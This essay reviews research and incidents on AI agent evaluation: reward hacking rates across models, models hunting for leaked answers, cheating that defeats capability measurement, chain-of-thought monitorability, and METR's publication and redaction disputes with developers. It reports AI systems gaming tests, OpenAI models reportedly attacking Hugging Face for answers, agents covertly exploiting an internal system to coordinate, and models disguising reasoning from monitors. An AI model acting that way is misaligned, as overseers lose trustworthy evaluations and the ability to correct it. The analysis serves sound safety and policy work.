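By June 2025, METR was reporting that recent frontier models were reward hacking. The best agents had only recently reached a time horizon of about an hour. Rogero reproduces one of METR's tests, in which a model hacked the reward in 80 per cent of attempts. Adding "Please do not cheat" made no difference, and asking the model to use only the methods that the task's designer intended raised the rate to 95 per cent. Christiano had expected a model's sense of what people would approve of to intervene at every step, but in this test the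 model kept hacking even when it was told explicitly what people wanted.

His explanation of where reward hacking comes from has held up better than his forecast. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models multi-step tasks that offered dishonest shortcuts. Two of them, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, share an architecture and their initial training on text. V3 was then trained mainly to imitate examples and took shortcuts 0.6 per cent of the time, compared with 13.9 per cent for R1-Zero, which was then trained with reinforcement learning.

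This is roughly what Christiano's argument implies, since he was defending agents made from models that imitate people. But the comparison isn't a controlled experiment, because the two models differ in all of their later training. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that labs keep their training recipes secret, which makes it impossible to isolate the effect of rewards in frontier models. Reinforcement learning also doesn't always produce a high rate of shortcuts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took none on Thaman's standard tasks, although models with rates near zero took more on harder versions.

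Difficulty mattered in Gui's tests as well. Gui asked coding models to fix bugs in three large open-source projects and removed every copy of the answer from the test environment. Nearly every model still searched for the answer, usually after an honest attempt had stalled. Gui thinks they learned to do this in training environments that leaked answers.

Cheating has also made agents harder to evaluate. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had run on the same scaffold. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* gives a time horizon of about 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, and about ten times as long if it counts as success. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found all five frontier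 models it tested cheated on cybersecurity tasks.

The most serious case came in July, when OpenAI models working on a hacking challenge during testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to get the answers to their test, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). Rogero adds that for over two months OpenAI's models had been exploiting an internal software system without the company knowing, at first to pass messages and coordinate. Much of the safety Christiano saw in decomposition came from people designing the links between the parts, but these agents made their own. Approved links can also spread bad behavior. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) studies how reward hacking spreads from one coding agent to another.

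Some developers have since reduced their models' rates of reward hacking. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) lists results that the security start-up Gray Swan published in December for 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra hacked the reward in 0.8 per cent of cases and Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1 per cent, against 50.9 per cent for Grok 4.7 and 62.8 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. OpenAI attributes the earlier GPT-6 Astra's better alignment partly to changes in how the company grades answers during reinforcement learning. So end-to-end training may be less hopeless than Habryka feared.

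Low rates on a test can be misleading, though. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Fable 5.2 in an environment with an obvious shortcut, and it cheated in 34 per cent of runs. Adding one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut this to 7 per cent. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line cut the rate only from 57 to 53 per cent. These results are tentative and come from a couple of days' work, but they suggest that some of the improvement depends on the model recognising a test.

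### Can people still read the reasoning?

Habryka expected training to make models plan internally rather than in writing, partly because RLHF rewarded short answers. Reasoning models instead write far more than their predecessors. A later commenter considered his prediction largely falsified, since language models of the current design struggle to reason reliably through even two steps without writing them down. Someone replied that models answer most questions correctly without showing their work, so only the hardest problems force them to write, and that they could learn to hide information in the text if training rewarded it.

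Whether people can rely on the text depends on two properties. Reasoning is faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer, and monitorable if a reader can use it to catch misbehaviour. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) argues that evidence for one does not establish the other. For example, a model could leave out many of the steps it used to solve a problem and still write that it planned to cheat.

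The evidence does not show a simple decline in faithfulness. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026) finds that larger models follow their written steps more closely, whatever later training they have had. In 72 per cent of the reward-hacking episodes that Thaman recorded, the chain of thought included an explicit rationale, which often treated the shortcut as ordinary problem-solving. These findings support Christiano's prediction that agents trained on outcomes would keep working in steps that look human. But a monitor that reads only the reasoning would have little evidence of the hacking in many of the remaining cases.

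Asking the model afterwards is an unreliable substitute. UK AISI found that models did not consistently acknowledge attempted cheating, and that they described it as wrong less than half the time. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) also challenges the hope that a model will necessarily expose its reasoning if it needs to write it out.

Training can make the problem worse. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) links badly specified rewards to reasoning that is harder to monitor. Rogero writes that when developers build a monitor of the reasoning into the reward, the model can learn to disguise its reasoning and continue to hack the reward. If a developer finds a plan to cheat in a chain of thought, penalising it may therefore only teach the model to stop writing such plans down.

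## How much evaluators should publish, and what they did publish

Christiano thought people could follow the steps of an LM agent, but readers of ARC Evals' first public report couldn't check this because the team left out the transcripts. The report, by Kinniment and colleagues, described four agents' attempts at 12 tasks. Three of the agents were built on GPT-4 and one on Claude.

### The August 2023 report

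The tasks measured progress towards autonomous replication and what the report called "adaptation", the ability to change approach when a plan fails. A system could qualify without being able to escape from its developer, because the team also wanted to cover cases where somebody steals or leaks the model. All 12 tasks were meant to be easier than replicating in the real world, so an agent that could do that ought to pass most or all of them.

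The simplest agent could only run commands and write down its reasoning. The others could also browse the web and delegate subtasks to fresh copies of the model. Each agent tried each task once, and nine of the 48 runs succeeded.

| Task | Agents that completed it |
|---|---|
| Find a password in a file system | 4 |
| Find a figure on Wikipedia | 2 |
| Make a phone call through an online service | 2 |
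| List the ten most-read BBC articles | 1 (2 more partly) |
| Set up an open-source language model on a rented server | 0 (1 partly) |
| Seven other tasks | 0 |

The seven other tasks ranged from counting the dogs in a picture to carrying out a phishing attack on a student who had agreed to take part. The agents often made a plausible plan and then got stuck on a practical obstacle. One agent had to make sure its own scaffolding would restart after a crash. It tested its work by shutting the scaffolding down, and kept running only because the testers had given it a dummy program.

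Kinniment and colleagues concluded that these agents were far from able to replicate, and that casual users of GPT-4 or Claude were very unlikely to build one that could. They did not conclude the same about the next generation of models, and they expected that more training could make even existing models much better agents.

### What the team withheld, and why

The August version left out complete transcripts, the agents' code, and the more detailed account of what the agents did well and badly. ARC Evals planned to share some of the material with labs and policymakers and invited safety researchers to ask for it.

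The team's best guess was that publishing more would have reduced risk. It cited Christiano's essay for the reasons, though it was less confident in them than he was and its staff had differing opinions. It also guessed that most of the relevant people would have approved. But some people who reviewed a draft for this kind of danger had significant concerns, so the team chose to be cautious for the time being.

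The team was trying to avoid the unilateralist's curse, in which a harmful act tends to happen because many parties can each do it alone and only the most optimistic one has to go ahead. Suppose ten groups each hold the same harmful document, and each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe to publish. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one publishes it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. A group can avoid adding to the problem by publishing only when most of the others would agree.

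Christiano accepted that small groups shouldn't act alone against the consensus about risk, but he thought the consensus favored sharing. He also didn't think withholding information was the safe default, since keeping people ignorant of what AI can do might itself lead to catastrophe. Withholding is at least easier to reverse than publishing, and ARC Evals later released much of what it had held back. By January 2024, when the team had become METR, the report linked to full transcripts and included the agents' prompts and a table of how each agent had failed at each task, but it still lacked the code.

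The team had a particular reason to take the worry seriously, because Auto-GPT's creator, Toran Bruce Richards, was inspired by a description in the GPT-4 system card. ARC Evals thought somebody would soon have built something similar anyway, because LangChain, a popular toolkit for building on language models, had developed independently before the team published its work. Other people were therefore already working on similar ideas, but without the description Auto-GPT might still have appeared later or attracted less attention.

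The episode also casts doubt on the team's choice of what to remove. A description was enough to inspire Richards, and the August report still explained how its agents worked, with a diagram. Leaving out the code and transcripts could slow down anyone copying the agents, but would do little to prevent the report from inspiring someone else to build their own.

One commenter worried instead that labs might compete for the best results on ARC Evals' tasks to prove that they had the most capable model. The commenter wasn't sure this would be bad, but suggested avoiding it by publishing only the best result on each task across all the models, which would still show policymakers what AI could do. The team replied that it had published only the number of agents that completed each task, which also made it hard to compare models.

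This anonymity didn't last. The January table identifies the agents only by number, but the transcripts include their names, so a reader can match them up with some effort. METR's later time-horizon series gives each model's result by name. Naming the models makes competition easier, but anonymous scores are of little use to a regulator who wants to know which company needs stronger safeguards.

### What withholding achieved

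Soon after the report came out, a programmer tried to reproduce its results with a new agent. It was similar to ARC Evals' simplest agent, with a web browser added, and ran on the programmer's laptop. After the programmer had spent perhaps two or three hours on the prompt, the agent had completed every task that any of ARC Evals' agents had completed. It also set up a Bitcoin wallet, which none of them had managed, and partly succeeded at counting dogs. It did not match their one partial success at setting up a language model. The programmer had not yet tried the last three tasks on the list, expecting the agent to fail.

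The redactions did not stop a competent programmer from building an agent about as good as ARC Evals' own. They protected little, because Kinniment and colleagues had deliberately built ordinary agents from publicly known techniques. Withholding the code would have mattered more if the team had found a much better design.

The redactions also made the results harder to interpret. One reader was surprised that no agent had counted the dogs, so he asked ChatGPT to write a script for it. He ran the script, told ChatGPT only what errors came up, and got reasonable counts. The team answered that it had never claimed GPT-4 couldn't do the task, that it had seen other agents solve it or come close, and that an agent working alone can fail because of something very small. With the transcripts, readers could have seen how close each failed run had come.

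Secrecy can also hurt safety researchers. A reader of Christiano's essay pointed out that those who keep their insights to themselves may not see where the field is going, while people who build AI products discuss it openly. Agents like Auto-GPT seemed to have surprised many safety researchers. The reader still thought that, on balance, most policies on information hazards should stay as they were for the moment.

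The programmer then had to decide whether to publish the new agent's code. Publication seemed harmless because anyone with some skill could easily rewrite the code. Someone objected that if the code is easy to reproduce, publishing it does less good as well as less harm, so ease of reproduction doesn't change whether publishing is good or bad on balance. If publication would do good *B* and harm *H*, and a fraction *p* of each would happen anyway, the net effect is (1 − *p*)(*B* − *H*).

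That is correct if the same fraction applies to both the good and the harm, but the fractions may differ. People who build agents for a living can rewrite simple code quickly, whereas a policymaker or a researcher from another field may never do it. Suppose publication would do 1 unit of good and 2 units of harm if nobody could reproduce the code. If half the good and 90 per cent of the harm would happen anyway, publishing adds 0.5 units of good and 0.2 of harm, so its net effect changes from harmful to beneficial. This fits Christiano's view that published information mostly helps outsiders, though he offered no measurement of who learns what.

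Another commenter suggested publishing the tests but keeping the best agents private. Labs could then test their own models, and researchers could build better benchmarks, without getting much help in building agents. This seems like a good rule for a strong new agent, but it hardly mattered for the programmer's simple one, which METR eventually published as part of a collection of tasks and tools.

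### Did most safety researchers favour sharing?

In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, Christiano says he believes most researchers who think about AI safety support sharing. He says most effective altruists may support it too, though he expects them to be among the most sceptical. He gives no figures for this belief, which is his answer to the unilateralist's curse. He says he would become more doubtful if he found that a majority of some relevant community was opposed.

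A few weeks later Ajeya Cotra, who worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, asked a similar question. She wanted to fund better measurements and forecasts of what language models could do in the real world. She expected this to make superhuman AI arrive sooner but thought the benefits would outweigh that harm, and she wanted to know whether most informed people would rather stop her. She wrote to 47 relatively senior people who had worked full-time for several years on reducing existential risk from AI, and 30 replied.

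| Overall view of the funding plan | Replies |
|---|---|
| Positive | 11 |
| Lean positive | 14 |
| No idea | 4 |
| Lean negative | 1 |
| Negative | 0 |

Of the 47 people, 25 were in favour, which is a majority even if all 17 who didn't reply were opposed. But the respondents were less comfortable with the plan than these totals suggest. When Cotra asked for their first instinct, 16 liked the idea and 11 felt torn.

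The survey is weaker evidence for Christiano's claim than it looks, because its questions were about funding benchmarks and forecasts, not about publishing transcripts or agent designs, which are the most disputed items on his list. Habryka's answer also depended heavily on the details of the project. He leaned positive, but thought it would be bad to fund a $5 million project that trained frontier models on a wide range of games. He thought smaller projects that fine-tuned existing models for less than $1 million were probably fine.

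Cotra also chose whom to ask, although she tried to include academics, lab staff, policy specialists and people from more pessimistic schools of thought. The replies were not anonymous, and she had much influence over the field's funding, so some respondents may have been reluctant to tell her that her plan was harmful. She was married to Christiano, who was one of the 30 respondents. One critic said that an independent party should have run the survey. Leaving out Christiano's reply would barely change the totals, but nobody can tell how much the lack of anonymity affected the other replies.

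Soares was one of the four who answered "no idea". He thought there was a good chance that evaluations would miss the real dangers and give people a false sense of security. Even accurate evaluations might not help, because he saw no workable plan for what to do once models became dangerous. He predicted that developers would either carry on, perhaps training their models in ways that defeated the warning signs, or realise they were in serious trouble and slow down drastically. In either case, he would rather work immediately on firm limits to AI capabilities.

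His objection applies to the benefit in Christiano's estimate that sharing does five to ten times as much good as harm. If nobody acts on the information, the benefit could be close to zero. Developers have since shown that they will sometimes act. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing reinforcement learning to improve safety. But they did so after a wave of incidents in which their models misbehaved, so this is only weak evidence that they would have responded to a published test result.

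### From the evaluator's redactions to the developer's

METR now publishes findings about models that outsiders can't use. For its first Frontier Risk Report, in 2026, METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without people knowing. METR has also published tests of the systems that OpenAI and Anthropic use to monitor their internal agents.

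Some of the caution of 2023 remains. Cotra, who now works on METR's investigations, says its report on the attack on Hugging Face had an appendix on methods but left out the prompts and code. She nevertheless thinks evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that readers can form their own views. This would also make it easier to spot an evaluator that was incompetent or too friendly to the company. Scientists outside the labs could also join in, and they have less to gain from fast progress than the labs' employees do.

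Her other argument is that companies learn about each other's safety work mainly from public documents, because sharing details privately with a competitor is socially and legally difficult. A company might object to publication for the same reason, since rivals who read these documents closely enough to copy a safety method can also copy anything in them that helps to build stronger models.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes a compromise. The company gives METR's staff access similar to an employee's, and METR publishes its results. Anthropic holds back information that could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, such as details of its computing power and training.

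METR used its access to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research in October, and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. The assessment explains that Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public, but METR could say whether Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but not most of its best evidence for them, which Anthropic thought could help other developers move faster. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and noted that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

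According to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. That makes the redactions a bigger problem, because another expert might have reached a different conclusion from the same evidence.

Private access did allow METR to disagree with Anthropic in public. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of the company's August report. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public could not examine all the evidence, but they learned something they would not have found in Anthropic's own report.

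Anthropic had faced the same problem earlier in 2026. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes Anthropic's explanation of a jump in capability in Claude Mythos Preview, which the company attributed to human research rather than help from AI. Anthropic's most direct evidence was interviews with the people involved, but it said this was the evidence it was "least able to substantiate publicly", because the details were research-sensitive. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which covers Anthropic's February risk report, METR tried to mark each place where its conclusions draw on non-public evidence. But METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out of the report.

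It is unclear from Christiano's essay who is right about the November redactions. He argued for publishing what models can do, but his list left out methods for training stronger ones, which the redacted evidence may include. Still, Anthropic's reason, its belief that rivals would learn something useful, conflicts with his expectation that the people pushing hardest for progress would learn least from publication.

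In 2023, ARC Evals chose what to remove from its own report, and it had no product to protect. Anthropic now makes that kind of decision, and it would lose money if its competitors caught up, whether or not this made the world more dangerous. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of its caution is about safety.

Liam Byrne, the chair of a UK House of Commons committee, wrote to Anthropic on 27 November 2026 to ask about the basis for the redactions. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December and gave the same reason. White added that the material was highly commercially sensitive and that Anthropic could not give it to the committee. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

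Existing laws would not necessarily make Anthropic publish the evidence. California's 2025 Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, including the results and the role of outside evaluators. But they can redact trade secrets if they describe and justify the redactions as far as they can without revealing those secrets. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and document the results, but the detailed documentation is for the EU's AI Office, not the public.
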